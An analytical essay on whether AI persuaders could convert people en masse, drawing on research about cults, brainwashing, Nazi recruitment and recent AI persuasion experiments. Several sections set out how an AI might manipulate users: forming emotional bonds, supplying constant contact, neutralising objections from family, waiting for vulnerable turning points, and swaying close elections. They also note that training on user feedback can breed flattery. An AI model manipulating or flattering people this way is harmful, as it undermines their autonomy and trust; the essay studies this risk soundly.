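# What research on religious and conspiracy conversion implies about the limits of mass persuasion by AI

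## What researchers mean by conversion, and the three limits they found

Sociologists of conversion study how people adopt a new religion, or another all-embracing worldview, and how they give it up. Since the 1960s, much of their evidence has come from new religious movements, the scholars' neutral term for what the public calls cults. Some of these are millenarian movements, whose members expect the world to end or change completely soon. More recently, researchers have also studied online conspiracy communities. They have found that recruits mostly arrive through people they already know, that few of those approached join, and that most who join soon leave.

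These findings bear on whether machine persuaders, AI systems that try to change what a person believes or does, usually in conversation, could convert people on a mass scale. One such system might talk to a billion people. No human missionary ever had that reach, so the record of human missionaries cannot settle the question alone. Missionaries may have been held back partly by a shortage of time and patience, and a machine could have more of both. They may also have been held back by something in the people they approached, which more conversation would do little to change.

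### What counts as a conversion

Researchers usually start from *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965), which defines conversion as giving up one ordered view of the world for another. This definition includes a move from Catholicism to communism but excludes a churchgoer who becomes fervent at a revival meeting, because that person already accepted the faith.

Conversion is harder to identify than to define, because people can profess beliefs they don't hold. In the group that Lofland and Stark studied, several people professed belief but the core members thought them insincere. Requiring deeds as well would have excluded these people, but it would also have excluded four others whom every core member regarded as converts, even though they did nothing for the cause. Lofland and Stark therefore distinguished two classes. Verbal converts profess the belief, and members accept them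 as sincere, but they take no active part. Total converts also give time, money or labour.

Snow and Machalek (1983), in *The Convert as a Social Type*, argue that conversion changes a person's "universe of discourse", the whole framework through which they interpret experience. They looked for signs of this change in how converts talk. Converts retell their earlier life as a mistake, trace everything that happens to a single kind of cause, act as representatives of the movement at work and at home, and refuse to compare their faith with any other. For example, when a newcomer to Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement with an American branch, likened its recruiting to Christian street witnessing, a convert of several years told the newcomer that the two were nothing alike.

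### A small group waiting for 1967

Lofland and Stark based their account on one tiny movement on the American West Coast. A woman they call Miss Lee, a former professor of social welfare, had arrived from Korea in 1959 with the teachings of a self-proclaimed messiah who promised to restore the world to Eden by 1967. She gained five totally committed converts in her first two years. Most members lived together, worked at menial jobs, paid their wages into a common treasury and spent their free time looking for recruits. The article uses pseudonyms, but Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, identify the group as the early American following of Sun Myung Moon, the Unification Church. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, the missionary was Young Oon Kim.

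The fieldwork ran from early 1962 to mid-1963, with lighter observation for another year. It included interviews with converts, their families and workmates, and people who had shown interest but gone no further. By mid-1963 there were 21 converts, and Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of them. From these cases they drew seven conditions for conversion, which they picture as a funnel. The group meant to convert America, so in principle every American was a possible convert, and each condition reduced the number who remained.

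Three conditions concern the recruit's life before any contact with the group. First, the recruit must feel tension, a sharp and lasting gap between their actual life and the life they think they should have. Second, they must habitually look for religious answers to their problems. People who blame their psyche or the social order can turn to psychiatry or politics instead. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital, never deciding which explanation of his troubles to believe. Third, the recruit must be a seeker, someone who is dissatisfied with the ordinary churches and is looking for religious answers elsewhere.

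Lester, who was 25 when he converted, met all three. He had visions, believed he would revive the church single-handedly, and was unhappy about his homosexuality. He had tried a Lutheran seminary and then organized Spiritualism, whose groups disappointed him because they cared little about larger theological questions.

The remaining four conditions concern timing and relationships. One is a turning point, when an old course of life has ended or failed. Lester had left the seminary and was losing interest in his graduate studies. Another is a bond of affection with at least one member. Lester grew strongly attached to Miss Lee and put his life in her hands, but for some weeks afterwards he still could not reconcile her doctrine with his intellect. Lofland and Stark repeatedly found that attachment came before belief, and wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's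 friends."

A recruit's outside ties, meaning bonds with people who do not belong to the group, must be absent or neutralized. Lester had many acquaintances but no close friends, and his relationship with his parents was strained, so nobody was close enough to him to object. A newly married student, by contrast, had begun to accept the teaching, but his wife could not. One evening he rushed in before a prayer meeting and announced in tears that he was finished with the group.

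A verbal convert becomes a total one through intensive interaction, meaning daily or even hourly contact with committed members. Five of Miss Lee's friends and neighbours said they agreed with her, but for many months none of them did much about it, until she moved in with two of them, a few dozen yards from two of the others.

A funnel of this kind leaves few people at the end because the pass rates multiply. If one person in five passed each of the seven conditions (an invented figure, for illustration), one in 78,125 would pass them all, or 12,800 out of a billion. If a machine could supply two of the conditions, the bond and the intensive interaction, to everybody, the number would rise to 320,000. That is 25 times as many, but still only about 0.03% of a billion. How far a machine could widen the funnel therefore depends on which conditions a recruiter can supply.

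Lofland and Stark reported that all their data fit the seven conditions, but they had drawn the conditions from those same converts, so the fit does not test the model. They conceded that a model based on one minor group might not generalize. Even so, James Richardson calls it the most often cited model in the field in his *Conversion* entry for the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. Later researchers have kept some of the seven conditions and dropped others.

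### The three limits

Studies of many other movements have since produced three general findings about recruitment. The first, the network limit, is that movements recruit mainly through personal ties, meaning friendship, kinship or affection between a member and a possible recruit. Cold contact, such as knocking on a stranger's door or sending a stranger an unsolicited message, seldom works. The second is that there is a ceiling on the share of a population that a movement can win. The third is that attrition, the rate at which members leave, is usually high.

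### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the early evidence comes from participant observation, in which a researcher lives or worships alongside the members. David Snow, for instance, spent a year and a half in Nichiren Shoshu as a nominal convert, attending about three meetings a week and giving testimony when called on. Some members who talked to him did not know he was a sociologist. Such an observer sees doubts and quarrels that a questionnaire would miss. But if a group has only a dozen members, the observer's own participation is a sizeable part of the activity being studied.

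The worst known case is *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 book by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter about a group that expected a flood and a rescue by flying saucers. The book became famous for its claim that the believers began recruiting in earnest after the flood failed to come. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, concludes from archival documents that the leader instead recanted, the group dissolved and its efforts to win converts stopped. Kelly also reports that the observers fabricated psychic messages, and that Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the story.

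Interviews and surveys reach more people, but mostly after they have converted, and converts' accounts of their own past are unreliable. Someone who now believes they were blind before joining the movement will remember their earlier life that way. Snow and Machalek think the new outlook reshapes converts' memories, not that converts are lying.

Studies that sample only joiners also can't show whether joiners had more problems than other people. Snow and Phillips studied 504 testimonies from Nichiren Shoshu's newspaper. The converts recalled about three personal problems each from before they joined, and 69 percent mentioned a spiritual one, such as a lack of purpose. In a 1957 survey of American adults, though, about 41 percent reported marital problems and 75 percent reported trouble raising their children. Without a comparison group of people who never joined, the converts' problems are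 weak evidence that tension causes conversion. The problems may still have been real, since Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, mention one study that measured well-being during a Unification Church workshop and found that participants scored lower than a matched group of outsiders.

Membership records don't rely on converts' memories. If a movement keeps records and will share them, a researcher can count who joined and when. But the records measure affiliation, which Greil and Rudy complain that researchers routinely mistake for conversion. Active members of one UFO group persistently doubted their leaders' teaching, and some Hare Krishna devotees may have committed themselves to the movement long before they understood its ideas. Movements also have reasons to inflate their numbers. Nichiren Shoshu claimed more than 200,000 American adherents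 around 1980, and Snow and Phillips, who report the figure, add that these adherents' commitment varied.

The nearest equivalent for conspiracy communities is dated forum posts, which let researchers read what people wrote at the time instead of what they remember years later. But these posts don't capture people who read without posting, and an account that goes quiet may belong to someone who stopped believing, changed usernames or got bored.

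Of these methods, only randomized experiments directly test cause and effect. The researcher randomly assigns who meets the persuader, so any later difference between the groups, beyond chance, was caused by the persuader. Nobody can ethically assign people at random to join a cult, so the experiments measure something much smaller.

### What a persuasion effect measures

Nearly everything known about AI persuasion comes from experiments like the one in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants in Britain first rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who tried to win them over, and rated the stance again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasion effect is the persuaded group's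 average final rating minus the control group's, adjusted for participants' initial ratings. If the persuaded group ends at 60 and the control group at 50, the effect is 10 percentage points.

An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten points, or that one person in ten went from total disagreement to total agreement while the rest didn't move. Even a person who switched sides completely has changed only one opinion, about a tax for example, and can keep the same friends, job and view of the world. Snow and Machalek drew this distinction when they wrote that conversion is "no casual change of attitude, opinion, or belief."

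A rating taken minutes after the conversation also can't show whether a change will last, just as a count of the people who come forward at the end of a sermon can't show how many will keep the faith. The eighteenth-century evangelist George Whitefield preached to crowds and moved on, while John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, gathered those he had stirred into small classes that met and instructed one another. Late in life Whitefield admitted that Wesley had been wiser and called his own followers "a rope of sand." When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants after a median of ten months, an AI effect of about 13 points had shrunk to about 2.

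Some experiments measure actions, which brings them closer to the line between verbal and total converts. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI conversations increased both signatures on a real petition and donations to the organization behind it. But the versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. The participants were also paid to take part, and signing or donating was a much smaller commitment than handing over one's wages and moving into a communal house.

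Agreement and conversion can even occur without each other. The student who left Miss Lee's group for his wife's sake still thought the message was probably true, and it took him months to stop believing it. When Miss Lee herself first joined the messiah's circle in Korea, she could not accept his teaching intellectually, but she stayed because she felt alive among his followers. A rating of agreement from 0 to 100 would have been high for the student on the night he left and low for Miss Lee in the weeks when she was becoming a missionary.

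## The view that machines will meet the same limits

Some writers expect machine persuaders to convert few people, as human missionaries have, because they think the audience sets the limit. They can point to the earlier scare over "brainwashing", a set of techniques that could supposedly replace people's convictions against their will. Much of the public, many psychologists and some courts believed in it from the 1950s to the 1980s.

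### Prisoners in Korea and China

The journalist Edward Hunter popularized the word "brainwashing", a translation of the Chinese *hsi nao*, in his 1951 book *Brainwashing in Red China*. Americans grew alarmed when their soldiers in Korean prison camps praised the Chinese Communists on the radio, signed peace petitions and confessed to germ warfare. Many people assumed that the captors had turned Pavlov's work on conditioning into a weapon.

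The psychologist Edgar Schein, who studied the returning prisoners, found almost no ideological conversion among them. *Brainwashing* (Schein, 1960) describes how the Chinese separated officers from their men, recruited informers, withheld letters from home and made everyone attend daily lectures. Prisoners who cooperated got more food and medicine, a strong inducement, since more than 40 percent of the men captured in the first winter died within six months. Estimates of the share of Americans who collaborated at least once ranged from 10 to 70 percent, depending on what counted as collaboration. Schein thought most of those who collaborated were trying to survive.

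The Chinese also arrested several hundred Western missionaries, businessmen and professionals on the mainland, and put some of them through a far more intense programme. The prisoner shared a cell with Chinese inmates who were further along in their own reform and who berated him day and night until he confessed. Schein divided the process into two phases. During "unfreezing", hunger, lack of sleep, humiliation and isolation broke down the prisoner's picture of himself. During "changing", he grew attached to one or more cellmates, came to see his past as they did, and regained human company by confessing. He became attached before he believed, as Miss Lee's recruits had.

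Even this treatment rarely produced a prisoner who still professed Communist views after release. Schein guessed that no more than about 50 Westerners went through the full process. Of those who came out sympathetic to Communism, several later wondered how they could have believed it, several wavered, and several kept their new convictions. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton interviewed 25 Western civilians and 15 Chinese for *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), and he too found few lasting converts among the Westerners. Lifton also listed the features of environments designed for total control over thought, such as control of information and a demand for confession. Critics of cults later applied his list to new religious movements.

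### From prison camps to new religions

Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had worked with Schein on the returned prisoners, made this extension in the late 1970s. She and the social psychologist Richard Ofshe argued that groups such as the Unification Church could overcome a recruit's free will without physical force. Schein's own 1961 book gave them some support, because it applied the idea of coercive persuasion to anyone whom "physical, social or psychological forces" kept from leaving.

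The public was ready to believe them after November 1978, when more than 900 members of the Peoples Temple died in a mass murder and suicide at Jonestown, Guyana. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, describes a survey about several cults conducted in Washington, DC, two months later. The researchers included a cult they had invented. One respondent in ten claimed to have heard of it, and more than a quarter disliked it. Some parents hired "deprogrammers", who kidnapped converts and held them until they renounced their faith.

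Most sociologists of religion rejected the brainwashing theory after studying the groups at first hand. Eileen Barker, who studied the Unification Church in Britain, found that nine in ten guests at its residential workshops never joined. Psychological tests gave little evidence that converts were unusually weak or disturbed. Barker also objected that the theory's supporters had rarely studied current members. They relied mainly on former members, especially deprogrammed ones, who condemned their old movements much more harshly than people who had left by choice. The economist Iannaccone (2006), reviewing these studies in *The Market for Martyrs*, treated brainwashing as a myth and described the typical convert as young, healthy, well educated and capable of rational choice. A minority disagreed, including the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, who defended a narrower version of the theory.

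### Brainwashing in court

David Molko's case shows what the courts had to decide. In January 1979 Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, was waiting at a San Francisco bus stop when two strangers invited him to dinner. They belonged to the Unification Church but said no when he asked if they had a religious connection. That night he boarded a van to their country retreat, where exercise, lectures and discussions filled the day and a member went with him even to the bathroom. No one told him which group he was with until the twelfth day. He stayed, gave the church $6,000 and became a member. Deprogrammers hired by his parents seized him as he left the California bar examination, and he gave up the church within three days.

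Molko and another former member sued the church for fraud. The church replied that both had learned its identity before they formally joined. They answered that by then its methods had left them unable to refuse. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn*, Mosk (1988), writing for the California Supreme Court, allowed the fraud claims to go ahead but left a trial to decide whether any brainwashing had happened. In a suit against the Hare Krishna movement, a California jury awarded $32.5 million, which the judge cut to $9.7 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*, an appeals court then rejected the brainwashing claim because the movement had not physically restrained the young woman in the case.

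Two years after the Molko ruling, a man on trial for mail fraud wanted Singer and Ofshe to testify that Scientology had manipulated him. In *United States v. Fishman* (Jensen, 1990), the federal judge excluded their theory because their professions did not generally accept it. Jensen compared a mugger with a harmless beggar. Everyone agrees that a mugger's knife at the throat overcomes the victim's will, but experts did not agree that words alone could.

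The professions were less united than some later summaries suggest. Iannaccone cites the American Sociological Association's signature on a court brief against the theory, but Jensen records that the association voted to withdraw after some members protested. The American Psychological Association also signed a brief, then withdrew to wait for a report from a task force that Singer chaired. The association rejected the report in 1988 as lacking scientific merit. Mosk and Jensen both cited Schein as an authority for the view that brainwashing is remarkably effective, but that view is hard to reconcile with his 1960 paper.

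### The argument from the precedent

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, collected much of this literature in *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’* (2013), which grew out of work for the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organization. Branwen drew a lesson about uploads, hypothetical human minds that run on computers: controlling them would not be as easy as applying the classic brainwashing techniques, because those techniques don't work. Applied to machine persuaders, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

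1. People join movements for friends and other benefits, and seldom because an argument has convinced them.
2. Better arguments would therefore win few additional converts.
3. Groups that tried hard to persuade people stayed small.
4. They stayed small mainly because of the people they approached, and not because their recruiters lacked skill, time or numbers.
5. So a machine that persuades better than any human will still convert few people.

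The early history of the Unification Church in America supports the claim that people convert through friends. In her first year Miss Lee tried lectures and press releases, and the group later tried radio spots and public meetings in rented halls. According to Iannaccone, none of these produced a convert, and every recruit came through friendship or kinship with a member. Mormon missionaries who visited the group became friendly with several members but never converted, which Iannaccone attributes to their ties to their own church.

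The second premise limits only a machine that relies on arguments. If people join for friendship and other benefits, a machine might succeed by offering those instead.

The movements were small. James Richardson, in a 1991 article that Branwen quotes, put the Hare Krishna movement and the Unification Church at no more than two or three thousand American members each. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Unification Church members, indignant listeners besieged the station. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, suggests that people thought the movements were large because they were so visible. Students at a Canadian university told her that British Columbia had hundreds of members, but after two days of searching she found that there were only four.

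Recruiters fell far short of their own targets. Steven Hassan, a former Unification Church member who became a leading advocate of the mind-control theory, recalled a goal of one new recruit per member per month. Starting from a single member, a group in which everyone met that goal and nobody left would have doubled each month and passed the population of the United States, then about 225 million, in 28 months. Hassan brought in two people in his first three months. But the shortfall could come from unwilling listeners, poor recruiters or members who left, so the figures alone cannot establish the fourth premise.

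### Why the limit might lie in the audience

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a general reason to expect machines to meet the same limits. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much harder to fool than the brainwashing theory implies. In his account, if listeners had regularly been worse off for believing what others told them, they would have evolved to stop listening. Communication survived only because people learned to filter it. They check whether a message fits what they already believe, whether the speaker is likely to know, and whether the speaker's interests match their own. Mercier calls this "open vigilance" because a good argument or a trustworthy source can still persuade people to accept an unwelcome message.

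Mercier also thinks exhaustion should make recruits more stubborn, because people who can't weigh a message properly fall back on rejecting whatever doesn't fit their existing beliefs. The brainwashing theory predicts the opposite, that tired and confused people lose their defences and will accept anything. Mercier accepts that false beliefs spread, but mostly where they suit what people already think or require little effort or sacrifice. Someone may repeat a wild rumour, for example, and never act on it. On this account, a machine could get many people to say they believe something but few to hand over their wages for it.

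Mercier's argument doesn't rule out large changes of mind. If listeners respond to good reasons, a machine with better reasons should persuade them more often, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that arguments hardly matter. Vigilance mainly hinders messages that conflict with people's interests. A machine could also look knowledgeable and well-meaning enough to pass checks that evolved for judging other humans.

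The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist accepted that an AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but saw no good reason to think that anything could create a "super-cult" that attracts even people who are normally very disinclined to join cults. In terms of Lofland and Stark's funnel, Hubbard was good at winning over seekers, but a super-cult would have to win over people who were not seeking at all. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that the most extreme case seen so far need not be the limit.

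An AI no more persuasive than Hubbard could still matter if it reached enough people, because even a small share of a large audience can be many converts. Branwen quotes a rough estimate from 2000 by Steve Plakos, who used figures favourable to Scientology: 8 million people exposed to it over 50 years and 150,000 still active, or just under 2 percent. The same share of a billion people would be about 19 million. That number is probably too high for a chatbot, since many of the 8 million may have sought Scientology out, while most of a billion chatbot users would be looking for something else.

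The fourth premise, that the limit lies in the audience and not in the recruiters, is the most open to challenge. Its best support comes from the Chinese prisons. Unlike missionaries, the captors had unlimited time, controlled their prisoners' food and company, and could stop them from leaving. If they still made few lasting converts, the obstacle seems to have been in the prisoners. Schein thought that prisoners really changed only if they were already predisposed to, however effective the prison was.

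But Schein also thought that conversion required a highly effective prison, and few prisons were. Almost all the successes came from one prison in Peking, which he attributed partly to its more skilled and motivated staff. Many other Western prisoners went through study and criticism sessions as an empty daily ritual. In the Korean camps, the lectures were so crude that one speaker told the American prisoners that very few of them owned cars. The low conversion rate therefore partly reflects bad persuaders, and a machine could be a better one. But a machine would have to persuade people who could leave, which the Peking staff never had to do.

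## The view that machines can get around the limits

Other writers think the limits come mostly from human recruiters, who get tired, can befriend only a few people at a time, and often meet a potential convert at a time when that person isn't receptive. They also doubt that the best human persuaders have come close to the upper limit of persuasiveness.

### Alexander's ladder

Scott Alexander's reply to nostalgebraist, who doubted that an AI could become a "super-Hubbard", begins with the burden of proof. Alexander imagined Socrates concluding that nothing can get colder than about 40 degrees Fahrenheit, because Athens never did. The true limit, absolute zero, is about 500 degrees lower, and physicists found it through experiment and theory. Nobody has a comparable theory of the limits of persuasion, so Alexander assumed that something could be more persuasive than anyone has been so far.

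Alexander also thought that nostalgebraist had picked the wrong record, because people stop calling someone a cult leader once the following is large enough. He ranked Hitler, who joined a party of 55 members and went on to rule Germany, one step above L. Ron Hubbard. He repeated stories of people who hated Hitler, went to a speech out of curiosity and came away committed to his cause. He ranked Muhammad above Hitler. Muhammad was a merchant who converted his family and then his friends, had to leave his city, won over another and came back with an army. Alexander worried about whatever might rank one step above Muhammad.

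Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes how a machine might get around the limits on persuasion. It would begin by imitating the best human persuaders, then add advantages that no human has, such as unlimited time to think between sentences and the chance to rehearse a conversation against simulated listeners. It could also combine the styles of several salesmen, and so might win over customers whom one of them alone would repel. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, in short conversations about policy, AI changed people's views more than expert persuaders did.

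Some people who take persuasive AI seriously don't expect a dramatic jump. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) predicted that progress would be slow and gradual and that defences would improve too, so public reasoning would get worse, but not massively worse.

The temperature argument shows only that nobody knows where the limit is, so the limit could still be close. Some skills have limits that people can reach. A careful ten-year-old, for example, can play noughts and crosses as well as any computer, because perfect play leads to a draw. If Mercier is right that listeners check what they hear, persuasion may have a similar limit. Alexander's ladder is meant to show that some humans have already gone far beyond Hubbard, but that depends on how much of Hitler's and Muhammad's success came from persuasion.

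### Did Hitler's speeches win votes?

The Nazi Party won less than 3 percent of the vote in 1928 and more than 37 percent in July 1932, while Hitler was speaking across the country. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (2018) tested whether his speeches caused the rise. Selb and Munzert identified 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking, and the March 1933 election. Total attendance was at least 4.5 million.

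The Nazi party chose where Hitler spoke, so simply comparing the places he visited with the places he didn't would be misleading. He tended to speak in populous areas and, once he began campaigning by plane in 1932, near airfields. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated each county's chance of a visit from its size, its distance from an airfield, the strength of the local party and other factors. They paired visited counties with unvisited ones that had about the same chance, then compared how the Nazi vote share changed in each from one election to the next. If the share rose by 12 points in the visited county and by 11 in its partner, for example, the estimated effect would be one point.

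Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's visits were within a percentage point of zero, and hardly any differed from zero by more than chance could explain. The estimated effect was negative from 1930 to July 1932, when the Nazi Party made its greatest gains. Repeat visits and bigger crowds made no clear difference. The largest effect was on turnout, which fell by 2.4 percentage points around his stops before the 1930 election, perhaps because Nazi violence kept opponents at home.

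Hitler's speeches clearly helped only in the presidential runoff of April 1932, which he lost. President Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign in person, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise* puts the gain at one to two percentage points in the areas where he held rallies.

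These estimates cover only what a visit added to everything else the party was doing. If Hitler's fame won votes equally in every county, a comparison between counties would miss it. Selb and Munzert also had too few membership records to tell whether people joined the party just after a speech.

Other Nazi propaganda did win votes. In *Going Viral*, Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues (2025) studied two marches through Hamburg in April 1932, using police records of the routes and results from 622 voting precincts. The Nazi vote share rose almost two percentage points more along the routes than in the least exposed areas. But the marches also repelled some voters, and in some precincts the party lost support.

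Up to half of the marches' effect reached people indirectly, through social contact. Caprettini and colleagues traced this contact using deaths from the 1918 influenza epidemic. Neighbourhoods where the flu had struck at similar times had probably been in close contact, and support for the Nazis later spread between them too. About 13,000 people took part in the marches, so onlookers could see how many others had already joined. An AI can't show people a crowd of supporters like this unless it has already persuaded the supporters.

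### Recruiters in the gymnastics club

Joining the Nazi Party was closer to conversion than voting for it, because members paid dues and campaigned. In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) counted 22,127 clubs and associations in 229 German towns, including choirs, sports clubs and animal breeders' societies. Between 1925 and January 1933, about 35 people per 1,000 inhabitants joined the party in towns with more clubs per head, compared with about 28 in the rest. After allowing for town size and the shares of Catholics and workers, a one-standard-deviation increase in club density was associated with at least 15 percent faster entry into the party.

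Clubs gave Nazi Party members a circle of people who already trusted them. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had been active in gymnastics clubs since 1904. After joining the party in 1929, he used his position in the clubs to win many new members. Another man had thought of the Nazis as criminals until he learned that a quiet colleague he admired was one of their local leaders. Club density mattered most while the party was still small.

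Towns with many clubs might already have been more nationalist, so Satyanath and colleagues also used the density of clubs in the 1860s. That density partly reflected the democratic revolution of 1848, so it was unlikely to reflect sympathy for Nazi ideas. It also predicted faster entry into the Nazi Party. But in German states with more stable governments, club density and party entry were unrelated. Personal ties seem to have helped the Nazis mainly where politics was already unstable.

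In cases like Wissner's, an acquaintance did the persuading, not Hitler. Hitler also needed an economic crisis and help from people in power. Nearly 6 million Germans were unemployed in 1932. The Nazi vote fell that November, and Hitler became chancellor two months later because conservative advisers persuaded the president to appoint him. He then controlled the state and, through it, the radio. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues found in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015) that pro-government broadcasts had slowed the growth of Nazi support in areas with access to radio. After Hitler took office and the broadcasts became pro-Nazi, the effect reversed.

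Alexander anticipated part of this objection, arguing that racism and discontent are common, yet there has been only one Hitler. But an outcome that rare may need rare circumstances as well as a rare person. Muhammad's place on the ladder raises a similar problem. In Alexander's own account, Muhammad's first converts were relatives and friends, and much of the later expansion came through conquest. An army can conquer a region without converting the people who live there. The ladder therefore ranks leaders by how much power they and their followers gained, which is a poor measure of how many minds one person can change by talking.

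A defender of the ladder could answer that a machine might organize people in addition to persuading them. It could back many would-be leaders at once, drop those who failed and wait years for a crisis. The machine might gain power this way, but it would rely on followings that human leaders can already attract. That is no reason to think it could convert people whom no human could.

### A shortage of recruiters

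A machine might not need to be more persuasive than a charismatic human if it had more time with people. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Risks from AI persuasion* that persuasion today is severely limited by how little personal conversation it involves. Canvassers and advertisers get a few minutes of someone's attention, while friends and partners get years. Barnes suspects that friends and partners have much more influence, though she says good data are hard to get. AI companions and assistants could spend as much time with almost everyone as a friend or partner does.

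Barnes imagines an AI companion that half of users would be emotionally attached to after some months, and that would influence their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. She also imagines an assistant that earns users' trust by being right about everyday matters they can check. They would then rely on it for things they can't check and let it decide what news they see. Wissner had a similar relationship with his clubs, which he had been in for 25 years before he joined the party.

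If people talked to the most powerful persuader Barnes describes for as long as they liked, half of them would come to trust it, even after a warning that it might lie. For the next few days, that half would prefer it to any other source of information. Their trust could be temporary, as long as they came back before it wore off.

Barnes was writing when OpenAI's GPT-3 was a current model. She estimated the chance that each system would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called her numbers "very made-up". She gave the companion and the assistant 30 percent each, and the most powerful persuader 15 percent.

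None of these writers works through Lofland and Stark's seven conditions, but their argument can be extended to each one.

| Condition for conversion | Difficulty for a human recruiter | What a machine might do |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting tension | Strangers hide their troubles | Notice distress over many private conversations |
| A habit of looking for religious answers | One doctrine has to suit everyone | Restate the message in terms of psychology or politics |
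| Being a seeker | Seekers are few and scattered | Recognize seekers from the questions they ask |
| A turning point | The recruiter has to arrive at the right time | Already be in daily use when the turning point comes |
| A bond with a member | Friendship takes many hours | Keep any number of people company at once |
| Weak or neutralized outside ties | Family and friends object when the recruiter is away | Answer objections as they come up |
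| Intensive interaction | Members have to live nearby | Be available at any hour |

A machine could offer company and constant contact to anyone, and some users do become attached to chatbots. It is less clear whether that attachment could draw them into a movement. Finding every seeker would not create new ones. Waiting would help more with turning points, because few people are at one in any given month, but most eventually leave a job, finish their studies or end a relationship.

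In the invented example used earlier, one person in five meets each condition. A machine that could supply the bond and the intensive interaction would convert 320,000 people out of a billion. If it could also wait for everyone's turning point, it would convert 1.6 million. If it could then win over people who were neither seekers nor inclined to look for religious answers, the total would be 40 million, or 4 percent.

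That last step adds by far the most people, but it is the most doubtful. Miss Lee taught one doctrine, so her converts shared a faith and could encourage one another in it. A machine that gave each person a different message might win many admirers who had little in common.

Outside ties could also make it harder for an AI to persuade someone. The AI could talk to the newly married student's wife as well as to the student, but she could ask another AI whether the prophecy was true. If defences improve as Kokotajlo expected, people who now have nobody to raise objections might be able to get them from an AI.

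### Can a machine learn to convert people?

Even if such a persuader is possible, developers might struggle to train it. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries many responses and becomes more likely to give the ones that scored well. This works best when the score is quick and reliable, as when a computer checks a proof or runs a program, but persuasion has no such test. As Barnes points out, people's answers straight after a conversation show only short-term effects, and people may not say what they really believe.

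Barnes replies that developers could survey people again later or watch how their use of a product changes. Each conversation lasts only minutes or hours, so persuasion should be easier to learn than carrying out plans over months or years, even if the score arrives days later. The machine could start by imitating skilled humans, and the listener's tone would give it a rough early score. Data would be affordable too, since $100 million would pay people for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour.

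This reply is convincing for short-term changes of opinion but less so for conversion. Most of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded ten months later, so a machine trained on the immediate ratings would have learned mostly from changes that did not last.

Training directly on conversions would provide far fewer examples. Barnes's $100 million buys 5 million hours of conversation. If each attempt took 100 hours (another invented figure), that would pay for 50,000 attempts. If one in ten succeeded, roughly the highest rate consistent with Barker's figures for the Unification Church's workshops, the machine would have 5,000 successes to learn from. Developers might also have to wait months to find out which converts had stayed.

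Companies already have plenty of data on one long-term measure, whether users come back. But Barnes warns that training on simple customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce what they already believe. A system trained this way might become very good at keeping people company, which would help with two of the seven conditions, but learn to agree with their worldview instead of replacing it.

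## The view that mass influence does not need converts

A third view holds that the record of cults measures the wrong outcome, because someone who wants to swing an election or steal a secret needs much less from people than a religious movement does. Even if AI persuaders win as few converts as the Unification Church did, they might do great harm by slightly changing many people's views, by making an opinion look more popular than it is, or by winning over a few people in important positions.

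### A close election

Suppose that 10 million people are going to vote, and that candidate A is about to lose to candidate B by one percentage point, or 100,000 votes. An AI that favours A talks to 30 percent of the voters and raises A's share among them by two points. That is close to the change in stated vote choice that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, measured among Americans who talked to a pro-Harris AI. The number of extra votes for A is

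10,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 60,000.

If all these people would otherwise have voted for B, each adds a vote to A and takes one from B. The margin then moves by 120,000 votes, and A wins by 20,000. If they would all have voted for minor candidates, the margin moves by only 60,000 and A still loses.

Nobody in this example has converted. With the invented pass rate of one in five at each condition, Lofland and Stark's funnel would leave 128 converts among the same 10 million people.

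An effect this small matters only in a close race. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point and notes that even this can matter when the margin is narrow. Hitler's rallies gained him a point or two locally in the runoff of April 1932, but he lost by about 16 points. Timing also matters, because only about a third of the effect that Lin and colleagues found in America remained a month later, and a third of 60,000 votes would not be enough for A.

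The 30 percent is the least realistic number in the example. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. They bought advertisements on Meta that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 typed at least two statements. At that rate, advertising to all 10 million voters would produce about 88,000 conversations. With the five-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, A would gain about 4,400 votes.

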